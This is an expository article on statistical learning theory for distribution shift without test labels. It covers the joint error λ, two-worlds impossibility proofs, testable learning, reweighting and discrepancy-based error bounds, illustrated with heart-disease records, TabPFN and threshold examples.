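# Learning under distribution shift without test labels: the unavoidable joint error and testable learning

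## The problem and its basic terms

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train a classifier and that of the data it is later used on. Most statistical guarantees in machine learning assume that the two distributions are the same. When they differ, the obvious remedy is to label a sample of the new data and count the classifier's mistakes, but labels can be slow or expensive to get, and often nobody collects them. Learning under distribution shift without test labels, also known as unsupervised domain adaptation, is the study of which guarantees about error are still possible without them.

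Heart disease diagnosis provides a small example of distribution shift. Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989), in *International application of a new probability algorithm*, built a diagnostic model from the test results of 303 patients at the Cleveland Clinic and tested it on three other groups of patients. Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues (1989) released the records as the public dataset *Heart Disease*. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran a similar experiment with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a set of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. They gave it labelled Cleveland records, each with 13 measurements such as age, type of chest pain and cholesterol. It correctly classified 82.4% of other Cleveland records and 66.8% of records from the Hungarian Institute of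 Cardiology.

The researchers could compute the second figure, 66.8%, only because they had the Hungarian diagnoses, which they had kept from the classifier. A hospital that installs such a system may well have the 13 measurements for each patient but no diagnoses. So the learner receives labelled examples from Cleveland and unlabelled records from Hungary, and it must output a classifier for the Hungarian patients without being able to compute that figure. In one version of the problem, it may instead reject the Hungarian data as too different from the Cleveland data.

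### Distributions, classifiers and errors

The theory models the two hospitals as two probability distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a patient's 13 measurements, and y is a label, +1 or −1. The learner's labelled examples come from the *training distribution*, and the examples used to judge the classifier come from the *test distribution*. Many papers call these the source and target distributions. The *marginal* of either one is the distribution of x alone. The learner sees only the inputs of the test examples, so it has samples from the test distribution's marginal but not from the full distribution.

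A *hypothesis* h is any function from inputs to labels. Its error on a distribution is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y].

The subscript in err_train(h) or err_test(h) shows which distribution the example is drawn from. The learner can't observe either probability directly. It can estimate the training error by the fraction of mistakes h makes on a labelled training sample, but it can't estimate the test error this way because the test examples have no labels.

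No learner can match every possible classifier, so the theory compares the learner's output with the best classifier in a set fixed in advance, called the *concept class*. The simplest useful class is the set of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, where the classifier f_t labels x as +1 if x is at least t and −1 otherwise. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The larger it is, the more examples a learner needs to estimate the errors of all classifiers in the class reliably at once. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1.

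The *optimal training error*, or opt, is the smallest training error that any member of the class achieves. For the class of thresholds, opt is zero if the labels switch from −1 to +1 at a single point. If a faulty instrument flips one label in ten at random, opt is 0.1, and fitting the data better will not lower it.

### Changed inputs and changed labelling rules

*Covariate shift* is a change in the marginal distribution of inputs while the rule that labels them stays the same. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, illustrate it with a spam filter trained on someone's company mailbox and then used on the same person's private mail. The private messages come from different kinds of senders and carry different kinds of attachments, so the filter may mistake many of them for spam, although the meaning of "spam" has not changed. In the opposite case,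 the mailbox stays the same but the task changes from catching spam to catching hoaxes, so only the labelling rule differs.

The heart records probably involve both covariate shift and a change of rule. Nguyen and colleagues describe the Hungarian data as coming from a different population with different measurement conventions. If the patients were only younger or healthier, that would be covariate shift. But a different convention for recording chest pain could change the rule, because the same entry may then go with a different chance of disease.

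Much of the work on the subject assumes covariate shift, partly because unlabelled data offers little else to work with. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call it the only kind of shift that one can identify without labels. If the labelling rule changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the unlabelled test set looks just like more training data. But Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that the assumption often holds. In their medical example, a disease's prevalence varies with the season, and its symptoms may also change as pathogens mutate and patients take partly effective drugs.

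### Harmful and harmless shift

Whoever runs a classifier cares less about whether the data has changed than about whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a definition. A shift is *harmful* for a classifier h when

err_test(h) > err_train(h) + tolerance,

where the user chooses the tolerance, say ten percentage points, and it is benign otherwise. (A user can also fix an absolute level, such as 80% accuracy.) *Failing Loudly* (2018) had already separated "malignant" from benign shifts along the same lines. The definition is about one classifier at a time, so a single change of population can be harmful for one system and harmless for its competitor.

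The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to how much it will harm accuracy. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues gave TabPFN men's records from the 1994 US census to learn to predict income, then applied it to women's records. The two groups differed sharply in working hours, occupation and capital gains, but accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.4%. They also tested a change from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, to CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers had gathered by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 67.0%. Yet the change from men to women was much larger by one rough measure. A detector that looks only at how far new inputs lie from the nearest training examples flagged a shift in every run on the women's records, but in only about a tenth of the runs on the new photographs.

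Under covariate shift with a fixed true rule, a classifier is wrong on a particular region of inputs, and its error is the probability that an input lands there. Suppose the true labels switch at 0.5 and the classifier switches at 0.45. It is wrong only between 0.45 and 0.5, so with inputs uniform on [0, 1] its error is 0.05. If every test input falls between 0.8 and 1, the test data covers only a fifth of the original range, but the error drops to zero. If instead nine tenths of the test inputs stay uniform and one tenth move into the strip between 0.45 and 0.5, most of the data looks as it did before, but the error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145, almost three times its old value. The effect of a shift on error therefore depends on how much probability it moves into or out of the region of mistakes, and nobody can locate that region exactly without test labels.

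### The joint error

Harm is a property of one classifier. The theory also needs a quantity that describes the two distributions and the concept class before anyone has picked a classifier, and the usual choice is the *joint error*, written λ:

λ = min over f in the class of [ err_train(f) + err_test(f) ].

Both terms use the same f. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) assumes that some hypothesis performs well on both distributions, and λ measures how well that assumption holds. If λ is small, at least one classifier in the class has low error at both hospitals, but if it is large, every classifier in the class has high error at one hospital or moderate error at both.

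For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in both training and testing, but the labels switch from −1 to +1 at 0.5 in training and at 0.6 in testing. The threshold f_t, which switches from −1 to +1 at t, is wrong on training inputs between t and 0.5, so its training error is |t − 0.5|. Its test error is likewise |t − 0.6|. The two errors add up to 0.1 for any t from 0.5 to 0.6, and to more for any other t. At t = 0.4, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The smallest sum that any threshold achieves is therefore λ = 0.1.

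In this example, opt and the best possible test error are both zero. Each distribution has a threshold that classifies it perfectly, and λ is positive only because the two thresholds differ. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore gives a learner no information about the size of λ. λ depends partly on the test labels, and Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that one cannot in general estimate λ without them.

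λ adds the error on the training distribution to the error on the test distribution, so it is not a measure of shift. When the two distributions coincide, λ equals 2·opt. For example, if the instrument that flips one label in ten is used at both sites on identical populations, λ is 0.2 even though there is no shift.

Covariate shift does not keep λ small either. Suppose that the true rule, the same at both sites, gives +1 to inputs from 0.5 up to 0.75 and −1 to all others. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.75, where the threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes. The test inputs are uniform between 0.75 and 1, where that threshold is always wrong. The best compromise is the threshold at 1, which answers −1 everywhere. It is right on the test inputs and wrong on the third of the training inputs that lie above 0.5, so λ is 1/3 even though the labelling rule never changed. This happens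 because thresholds cannot express the rule, although one of them fits the training inputs perfectly. Adding intervals to the class would reduce λ to zero but increase the VC dimension.

The two standard settings differ in what they assume about λ. In the *realizable* setting, one classifier in the class is correct on both distributions, so λ = 0. This is a stronger condition than opt = 0, as the last two threshold examples with clean labels show. In the *agnostic* setting, λ can take any value, and a learner's guarantee has to allow for it. Most real problems are agnostic, if only because diagnoses and other human labels contain errors.

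### Halfspaces and the standard training distributions

Thresholds are enough to explain the definitions, but they hide the computational difficulty, which comes with many input variables. The standard test case there is the *halfspace*, a classifier of the form

f(x) = sign(w · x − τ),

where x has d coordinates, w is a vector of length one and τ is a number. It weights the coordinates, adds them up and answers +1 if the total reaches τ. A medical risk score with a cut-off is a halfspace, and with d = 1 and w = 1 it reduces to a threshold. When τ = 0 the boundary passes through the origin and the halfspace is called homogeneous. Researchers then go on to richer classes, such as intersections of several halfspaces or decision trees.

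Two marginals recur throughout the theory. Under the *standard Gaussian*, the d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the *uniform distribution on the hypercube* {−1, +1}^d, each coordinate is an independent fair coin flip, which is a natural model for a list of yes-or-no features. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) assumes that the training inputs follow one of these distributions, or a similarly regular one, and assumes nothing about the test inputs. Hospital records don't look like either distribution, but the assumption reduces the computation that learning requires. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that without some restriction on the training inputs, even halfspaces are intractable in this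 kind of problem.

The Gaussian is helpful because two homogeneous halfspaces disagree on a Gaussian input with probability equal to the angle between their vectors w, divided by π. A learner with low training error has therefore found nearly the right direction, which remains useful on test data with a different distribution.

Training data is much less informative when the halfspace is far off-centre. When τ is the square root of d, a Gaussian input lands on the +1 side with probability at most e^(−d/2). For d = 100 that is about 2 × 10⁻²², so a training sample of any realistic size almost certainly contains only the label −1, and the learner can't determine the direction of w from it. The test distribution may still put all its inputs on the +1 side.

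## Proofs that test error cannot be controlled without test labels

In principle, a large enough training sample would reveal the direction of even a far off-centre halfspace. Other failures persist however much data the learner collects, because it never receives the test labels it needs. Several groups of researchers have proved such results using the same form of argument.

### Two worlds with the same data

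The argument uses two possible worlds with the same training distribution and the same marginal distribution of test inputs. They differ only in the labels of the test inputs, which the learner doesn't see. The learner's output depends only on its data and any random choices it makes, so the output has the same distribution in both worlds. If the correct answers differ between the worlds, the learner must fail in at least one.

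The size of the failure is easy to calculate. Let g and g′ be the rules that label the test inputs in the two worlds, and let h be any hypothesis. Wherever g and g′ differ, h agrees with exactly one of them, because there are only two labels. Each such input therefore counts as a mistake in exactly one world, which gives

err_g(h) + err_g′(h) ≥ Pr[g(x) ≠ g′(x)],

where x is a random test input. At least one of the two errors is at least half of the right-hand side. If the two rules disagree on every test input, h has an error of 1/2 or more in one of the worlds, which is no better than tossing a coin.

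The inequality holds for every hypothesis, so it applies to any learner, even one with unlimited computing time. The world in which the learner fails may depend on the random sample, but every output fails in at least one of the two worlds. So in one of them the learner fails with probability at least 1/2.

### A lower bound in terms of λ

Klivans and colleagues apply this argument to TDS learning, where the learner may reject instead of outputting a classifier. It must accept when the training and test marginals are equal (completeness), and if it accepts, the classifier's test error must be within a specified bound (soundness). Each requirement may fail with probability at most δ. Without completeness the problem would be trivial, since a learner that always rejects would satisfy soundness.

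Their theorem limits how good the promised bound can be. It covers any class that is closed under complement, meaning that whenever the class contains f, it also contains the classifier −f, which reverses every label. Halfspaces have this property, because reversing the signs of w and τ swaps the two sides. For such a class, no learner with finite samples can promise a test error of at most

λ(1 − 2η) + ε,

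for any η between 0 and 1/2, any ε below η/2 and any δ below 1/3. Since η can be as small as one likes, the theorem excludes every guarantee that multiplies λ by a constant less than 1 and adds a sufficiently small ε.

To prove it, let f be any member of the class. Suppose f labels the training inputs, and the training and test inputs have the same marginal distribution. In the unchanged world, f also labels the test inputs, so it makes no mistakes on either distribution. Hence λ = 0 and the promised bound is ε. In the flipped world, −f labels the test inputs. Any classifier then labels each input correctly under exactly one of the two distributions, so its training and test errors add up to 1. Hence λ = 1 and the promised bound is 1 − 2η + ε.

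The marginals are equal in both worlds, so the learner has to accept. Suppose its output meets the promise in both. Then the output disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs in the unchanged world, and with −f on at most a fraction 1 − 2η + ε in the flipped world. The second bound implies that it disagrees with f on at least a fraction 2η − ε. Both bounds can hold only if ε is at least η, but ε is less than half of η. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, for example, the output would have to disagree with f on at most 4% of inputs and also on at least 16%.

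The proof still works if the learner is allowed to fail with a small probability. The learner may reject, violate its guarantee in the unchanged world, or violate it in the flipped world. Each has probability at most δ, so if δ is below 1/3, there is a positive chance that none of them happens, and then the impossible output would have to exist. Klivans and colleagues reach the contradiction through a testing program that runs the learner, checks the output on fresh labelled training examples, and rejects if the output gets more than a fraction 3η/4 of them wrong. The program would usually accept in the unchanged world and usually reject in the flipped one, although its input is the same in both.

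The class contains −f, which has zero test error in the flipped world, so a poor choice of class does not explain the failure. The learner fails because it has no way to know that it should choose −f.

Klivans and colleagues call the construction contrived because, in their view, the training distribution carries too little information about the test distribution for meaningful learning. The objection is fair. Nobody expects the training labels to help when every label flips, and a bound of λ = 1 is empty because no classifier has an error above 1. The example also doesn't rule out better guarantees at small λ, such as λ² + ε, because λ² equals λ at both 0 and 1. A learner that knew λ would avoid the problem, since it could reverse all its answers when λ = 1.

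### The same limit when λ is small

An example with two possible worlds that differ only in a threshold answers all of these objections. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1] in both training and testing, and the training labels switch from −1 to +1 at 0.5. The test labels switch at 0.4 in one world and at 0.6 in the other. This could happen if two hospitals diagnose a disease from the same blood measurement but use slightly different cut-offs, and nobody has recorded which hospital's cut-off is higher.

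The world with the switch at 0.6 is the earlier example of the joint error. The other world is its mirror image, so λ is 0.1 in both. The training and test marginals are equal, so a TDS learner has to accept.

The two test rules disagree only between 0.4 and 0.6, which contains a fifth of the inputs. By the inequality above, any classifier's errors in the two worlds add up to at least 0.2, so one of them is at least 0.1. The threshold at 0.5 has an error of 0.1 in each world, while the threshold at 0.4 has an error of 0 in one and 0.2 in the other. A classifier outside the class, such as one that switches labels several times between 0.4 and 0.6, can't reduce the larger error below 0.1 either.

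The same argument works for values other than 0.1. If the test labels switch at 0.5 − s or 0.5 + s, for any s up to 0.5, then λ = s in both worlds and the learner's error is at least s in one of them. So no guarantee can fall below λ for any λ from 0 to 0.5. For example, a guarantee of λ² + ε is impossible for small ε, because at λ = 0.1 it would require an error of about 0.01. Knowing λ doesn't help the learner, because λ is the same in both worlds.

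The same difficulty applies to a program that only estimates the error of a given classifier. For the threshold at 0.4, the correct estimate is 0 in one world and 0.2 in the other, but the program receives the same data in both.

With a few test labels, the learner could probably work out which world it is in. Each random test input has a one-in-five chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.6, where the worlds' labels differ. With 20 labelled test examples, the chance that at least one falls there is almost 99%. A million more training examples and a million more unlabelled test inputs would not help the learner identify the world.

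### Why covariate shift does not remove the problem

In the threshold example, the labelling rule changes although the inputs don't, so covariate shift fails. One might hope that learning becomes possible once the rule stays fixed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this assumption is not enough. They examined three assumptions:

- The marginals are similar, in the sense that their discrepancy (the largest difference in how often two classifiers of the class disagree) is small.
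- λ is small.
- Covariate shift holds.

They ask whether a learner with enough data can bring its test error as close as desired to that of the best classifier in the class, if the assumed quantities are small enough. An error bound that Ben-David and three other co-authors published in 2006 implies that similar marginals and a small λ together make this possible. The threshold example is consistent with this, because its unavoidable error shrinks as λ does. But if either of these two assumptions fails, every learner does badly on some problem, even under covariate shift.

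In an example where λ may be large, 2,000 points lie in order along the interval from 0 to 1. The training inputs are uniform on the 1,000 odd-numbered points, all labeled −1. The test inputs are uniform on the 1,000 even-numbered points. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one. The discrepancy is therefore at most 0.001, and using more points makes it smaller.

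Now let every even-numbered point have the label +1 in one world and −1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in both training and testing, so a single rule can account for all the labels. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, but every test input has the opposite label. Whatever the learner outputs, its test error is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. λ is 0 in the world where all labels are −1, and 0.999 in the other. Ben-David and colleagues show that a construction like this works for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs, and for any sample size.

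The example shows that covariate shift assumes little on its own. It constrains only the labels of inputs that occur in both distributions, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that when the number of possible inputs is much larger than the sample sizes, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels in the two samples is then consistent with covariate shift. Two hospitals will rarely see patients with exactly the same 13 measurements, so covariate shift is useful only with a second assumption that relates a patient's diagnosis to those of similar patients.

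### When reweighting helps and when it ruins the result

In the other theorem, λ is small but the marginals may differ. Its construction also shows what can go wrong with *reweighting*, a common way of using unlabelled test data. The learner weights the training examples so that the weighted training inputs resemble the test inputs, then picks the classifier with the smallest weighted training error. For instance, if elderly patients are more common in the test data than in the training data, their training records get larger weights.

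Ben-David and colleagues compare two tasks with thresholds. The version here uses one choice of numbers and is a mirror image of theirs, because their thresholds assign +1 on the left. In both tasks, the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with the label −1 between 0.1 and 0.3 and +1 everywhere else, and the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.1. The test labels are all +1 in one task, matching the training labels in that region, and all −1 in the other.

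No threshold fits the training labels perfectly. The best one switches at 0.3 and is wrong only between 0 and 0.1, so its training error is 0.1. A threshold at 0 predicts +1 everywhere and has a training error of 0.2. Reweighting puts all the weight on the training examples below 0.1, whose labels are all +1, so it leads to the threshold at 0.

| Labels of the test inputs | λ | Test error without reweighting (threshold at 0.3) | Test error with reweighting (threshold at 0) |
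|---|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| All −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Reweighting lowers the test error from 1 to 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other, and the learner can't tell from its data which task it has. In both tasks the discrepancy is 0.9 and λ is fairly small. Narrower intervals make λ smaller. If the training labels are −1 between 0.01 and 0.03 and the test inputs lie below 0.01, λ is 0.02 in one task and 0.01 in the other, and reweighting has the same effect on the test errors.

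The second task violates covariate shift, which reweighting assumes, because the training labels between 0 and 0.1 are +1 and the test labels there are −1. For the tasks in the table, someone with good reason to believe in covariate shift should therefore reweight. To prove their theorem, however, Ben-David and colleagues replace the inputs in the test region with the alternating grid, so that training inputs fall only on odd-numbered points and test inputs only on even-numbered ones. Both tasks then satisfy covariate shift, and the errors in the table stay the same. Every other learner also has an error of at least 1/2 in one of the two tasks.

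The grid also has a weakness as a model of real data, because one of the tasks gives opposite labels to almost identical inputs. If the input were a patient's cholesterol reading, a tiny change would reverse the diagnosis, and another tiny change would reverse it again. The theorem is correct, but it leaves open whether learning is impossible when such patterns can't occur, or when the training data covers every input the test data can contain.

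### Samples that grow with the number of possible inputs

Full coverage makes the problem solvable in principle, because a large enough training sample will contain every possible input with its label. But Ben-David and Urner (2012) found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under assumptions that seem to make the task easy.

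Redko and colleagues set out these assumptions in detail. The set of possible inputs X is finite, and covariate shift holds. The concept class has only two members, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1, and one of them is right on every test input. The discrepancy is zero. Finally, the *weight ratio* is at least 1/2, which means that every input is at least half as likely in training as in testing. One labelled test example would be enough to identify the correct classifier. But without test labels, no learner can achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ < 1/2, if the total number of training and test examples is below

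√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

For example, suppose an input is a list of 40 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible inputs. With ε and δ both 0.1, the learner needs at least 810,000 examples. With 100 answers, it needs at least 8.7 × 10¹⁴ examples.

A simple case that fits the assumptions shows where the square root comes from. A random split divides the input set X into two equal halves, one labeled +1 and the other −1. The training inputs are uniform over all of X, and the test inputs are uniform over one of the halves. The learner only has to find out which half the test inputs come from. Each input in that half is twice as likely in testing as in training, so the weight ratio is exactly 1/2.

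Because the split follows no pattern, a labelled training input helps predict a test input's label only if the two inputs are identical. Any given training input matches any given test input with probability 1/|X|. With 100,000 training inputs and 100,000 test inputs, there are 10¹⁰ pairs, so if |X| is 10¹², the expected number of matches is 0.01. The learner will almost certainly have to guess. Matches become likely only when each sample has roughly √|X| examples, because the number of pairs then approaches |X|.

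Both classifiers in this class have a training error of 1/2, so λ is 1/2 although one of them is perfect on the test data. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts this with the case where some classifier in the class is perfect on the training data. If the weight ratio of every single input is at least C, then any classifier h satisfies

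err_test(h) ≤ err_train(h) / C.

With C = 1/2 and a training error of 0.01, the test error is at most 0.02, and the learner needs no test data. In the example with two halves, the training error is 1/2, so the same formula gives a useless bound of 1. It therefore matters greatly whether the class fits the training data or only the test data. The learner can use labelled examples to check how well the class fits the training data, but not how well it fits the test data.

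Random labels on a finite set may again seem artificial, so Ben-David and Urner also proved a version that excludes abrupt changes. The inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube, and inputs with opposite labels are at least a distance of 1/L apart. The learner then needs at least

√((L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ)))

examples in total. A grid with spacing 1/L has (L + 1)^d points in the cube, and points that far apart may have any labels, so such a grid can play the part of X. With 13 measurements, L = 9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 million examples, compared with the 303 patients in the Cleveland study. This figure is for the worst labelling that the assumption allows. The correct rule for heart disease is probably much simpler.

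Smoothness does help once the learner has enough training data. Ben-David describes a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each test input the label of the closest training input. If covariate shift holds, the weight ratio is positive, and the labels are clean and smooth in this sense, the method can reach any desired test error without unlabelled test data. But the number of training examples the guarantee requires grows exponentially with d.

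The large sample can be unlabelled. Ben-David and Urner analyse a learner that discards every training example whose input doesn't appear in the unlabelled test sample, then fits a classifier from the class to the rest. In the example with two halves, only training examples with the correct label would remain. Redko and colleagues report that this learner needs no more labelled examples than usual for a class of that VC dimension, adjusted for the weight ratio. However, the number of unlabelled test inputs has to grow slightly faster than |X|. Unlabelled data is often much cheaper than labelled data, so this method can be worthwhile, but not when |X| is as large as 2¹⁰⁰.

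In some cases, a single unlabelled test input is enough for the learner to choose a good classifier. Redko and colleagues describe a task with three possible inputs on a line: the origin, labelled −1, and a point on each side of it, labelled +1. The training data contains all three equally often, but the test data contains only the origin and one of the outer points. The learner has to output a halfspace, and no halfspace is right on all three inputs. A learner that ignores the test inputs can't know which outer point matters, so its test error is at least 1/2 on one of the two possible test distributions. Seeing an outer point once in the test data is enough to know which distribution it is. The learner can tell the two apart from unlabelled data because their marginals differ, which would be impossible if only the test labels differed.

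### How often the bad worlds occur

Better algorithms, larger networks and more unlabelled data cannot overcome the limit set by a two-worlds proof, because its inequality holds for every possible output. Only test labels or an assumption that excludes one of the worlds can. The proofs don't measure how common such pairs of worlds are in practice, and a learner that would fail badly in one world may still do well if that world never occurs.

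Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases, and propose averaging over tasks instead. In their model, a task consists of a training marginal, a test marginal and a shared labelling rule, and is drawn at random. The learner knows the probability of each task but not which one was drawn. They prove that the best strategy is to output, for each test input, the label that is most probable given all the data. With two labels, the average error of this strategy is the probability of the less likely label, averaged over the test inputs.

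In the grid example, suppose the world in which the test labels are all +1 has probability p. If p is 1/2, the best possible average error is 1/2, as bad as the worst-case result. If p is 0.01, the learner should always answer −1, and its average error is 0.01. It still gets every test input wrong in the rare world, and it cannot detect this from the data.

Dong and colleagues also propose a measure of task difficulty based on the learner's remaining uncertainty about the test labels. They measure the uncertainty about each label by its entropy, which is 1 bit when both labels are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If U is the average entropy over the test inputs and e* is the error of the best strategy, then every learner's average error is at least U²/4 + e*². For p = 1/2, this bound is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the true minimum error. For p = 0.01, the bound is about 0.002,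 well below the true minimum of 0.01.

The averages depend on p, which the learner can't estimate from a single task's data because that data looks the same in both worlds. A realistic value would have to come from experience with many earlier tasks whose test labels someone eventually collected. Ben-David's lecture lists the same gap as its first open question, which is what assumptions make sense in practice.

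## Bounds on test error and the term that cannot be measured

Since no learner can guarantee a test error below λ, the most one can hope for is a guarantee of λ plus quantities that the learner can measure. The classical bound has this form:

err_test(h) ≤ err_train(h) + discrepancy + λ.

The bound holds for every classifier h in the concept class and any two distributions. Its proof takes three lines, and most later refinements came from asking which line makes the bound looser than necessary.

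### The triangle inequality

Write dis_train(f, f′) for the probability that two classifiers f and f′ disagree on a random training input, and dis_test(f, f′) for the same probability on a test input. The discrepancy is the largest value of

|dis_test(f, f′) − dis_train(f, f′)|

over all pairs of classifiers in the class. Let f* be the classifier with the smallest joint error, so that err_train(f*) + err_test(f*) = λ. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David and colleagues derive the bound as follows:

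1. err_test(h) ≤ err_test(f*) + dis_test(h, f*). If h mislabels a test input, then either f* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree.
2. dis_test(h, f*) ≤ dis_train(h, f*) + discrepancy. This follows from the definition of the discrepancy.
3. dis_train(h, f*) ≤ err_train(h) + err_train(f*). If two classifiers disagree on a training example, at least one of them is wrong.

Combining the three lines gives the bound err_train(h) plus the discrepancy plus λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of f*. Lines 1 and 3 apply the triangle inequality, with the probability of disagreement as the distance.

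Sometimes the bound is exact. In the earlier example with uniform inputs and labels that switch at 0.5 in training and at 0.6 in testing, the discrepancy is zero and λ is 0.1. The threshold at 0.4 has a training error of 0.1, so its bound is 0.2, which equals its test error. The threshold at 0.6 has the same training error and the same bound, but its test error is zero. The bound doesn't separate the two because the learner's data don't show in which direction the labels' switch point moved.

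### What the data can and cannot estimate

The learner can estimate the training error from labelled training examples. The discrepancy depends only on how often classifiers disagree with each other, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. Suppose the learner has m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and the class has VC dimension d. Ben-David and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound remains true if the learner uses the discrepancy between the two samples and adds

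4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

Halfspaces on 13 measurements have VC dimension 14. With δ = 0.05 and 303 records from each hospital, the extra term is about 3.1, which makes the bound useless. It falls to 0.67 with 10,000 records from each and to 0.08 with a million. The formula allows for the worst possible distributions, so the real sampling error is often much smaller.

One way to calculate the discrepancy is to train a second classifier that separates training inputs from test inputs. This separator must assign one label exactly where some pair of classifiers from the original class disagree, and the other label everywhere else. If the best such separator is wrong on a fraction e of an equal mixture of the two samples, the discrepancy between the samples is 1 − 2e. An error of 50% therefore means a discrepancy of zero, and an error of 10% means 0.8. Finding the best separator can take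 impractically long, so experimenters usually use an approximation.

Neither labelled training data nor unlabelled test data gives an estimate of λ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced the first version of the bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and explained there why this differs from ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, a large training sample shows when a class is unsuitable, because every classifier in it has a high training error. Under distribution shift, a labelling rule can match some classifier perfectly on the training inputs and still be far from every classifier in the class on the test inputs. They expected this not to happen in realistic problems with a sufficiently rich class, since the rule is usually about equally simple on both distributions, but they did not measure it. In their follow-up a year later, *Learning Bounds for Domain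 Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues left λ out of their calculations because it was unknown and, in their judgement, small for many tasks.

Most later bounds also contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. Redko and colleagues list 24 families of bounds in their survey and mark 16 as having such a term. Some of the exceptions concern easier problems, in which the learner has a few test labels or the test distribution is a mixture of several training distributions.

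### From global to localized discrepancy

The obvious way to measure the difference between two marginals is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability of any event. It has two drawbacks. Two finite samples of real-valued inputs usually share no points, so the event "x is one of the test points" separates them perfectly even when both come from the same distribution. The distance also includes differences that cannot affect the error of any classifier in the class.

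The 2006 paper therefore considered only events of the form "f outputs +1", for f in the class. This removed both drawbacks but was slightly too restrictive, because the proof requires events of the form "f and f′ disagree". Blitzer and colleagues described their repair as a small correction, but without it the bound can fail completely. Consider homogeneous halfspaces in the plane, with training inputs spread evenly over the eastern and western quarters of a circle and test inputs over the northern and southern quarters. Every halfspace outputs +1 on half of each distribution, so the 2006 distance is zero. Suppose the true labels are +1 on the north-eastern side of the diagonal. The halfspace that outputs +1 on the south-eastern side is right on every training input and wrong on every test input, so its test error is 1 even though its training error, the 2006 distance and λ are all zero.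 With the corrected definition, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound holds.

Even the uncorrected distance was informative in practice. Ben-David and colleagues adapted a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from the *Wall Street Journal* to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing a word and its context:

| Representation | Training loss | Approximate distance (at most 2) | Error on biomedical text |
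|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations chosen to link the two kinds of text | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Only the last representation made both measurable terms small, and it had the lowest test error. The bound was much weaker as a numerical guarantee. Blitzer and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative, and found that training on products more distant from clothing led to more errors on clothing reviews. But their estimated distance from clothing was 0.78 for books and 0.715 for DVDs, and either figure alone exceeds the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

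In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the discrepancy beyond classification by replacing disagreement with any bounded loss between two predictions, such as the squared difference between two predicted prices. They also estimated the discrepancy using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the observed inputs and can give smaller sampling terms than the VC dimension.

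They also objected to the classical bound itself. Let f_train and f_test be the best classifiers for the training and test distributions. Their alternative is

err_test(h) ≤ err_test(f_test) + dis_train(h, f_train) + discrepancy + dis_train(f_train, f_test).

Suppose that a faulty instrument flips one label in ten at two identical sites. The best classifier has a test error of 0.1. The classical bound for it is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3, which counts the same noise three times, while the alternative gives exactly 0.1. In other cases the alternative is worse. Suppose the class contains only two classifiers, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1. If all training labels are +1 but 51% of test labels are −1, the classical bound for always predicting +1 is 0.51, the true error. The alternative gives 0.49 + 1 = 1.49, because f_test is the classifier that always predicts −1, which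 has a slightly lower test error but disagrees with the first classifier on every input. The alternative is also no easier to measure, since nobody can identify f_test without test labels.

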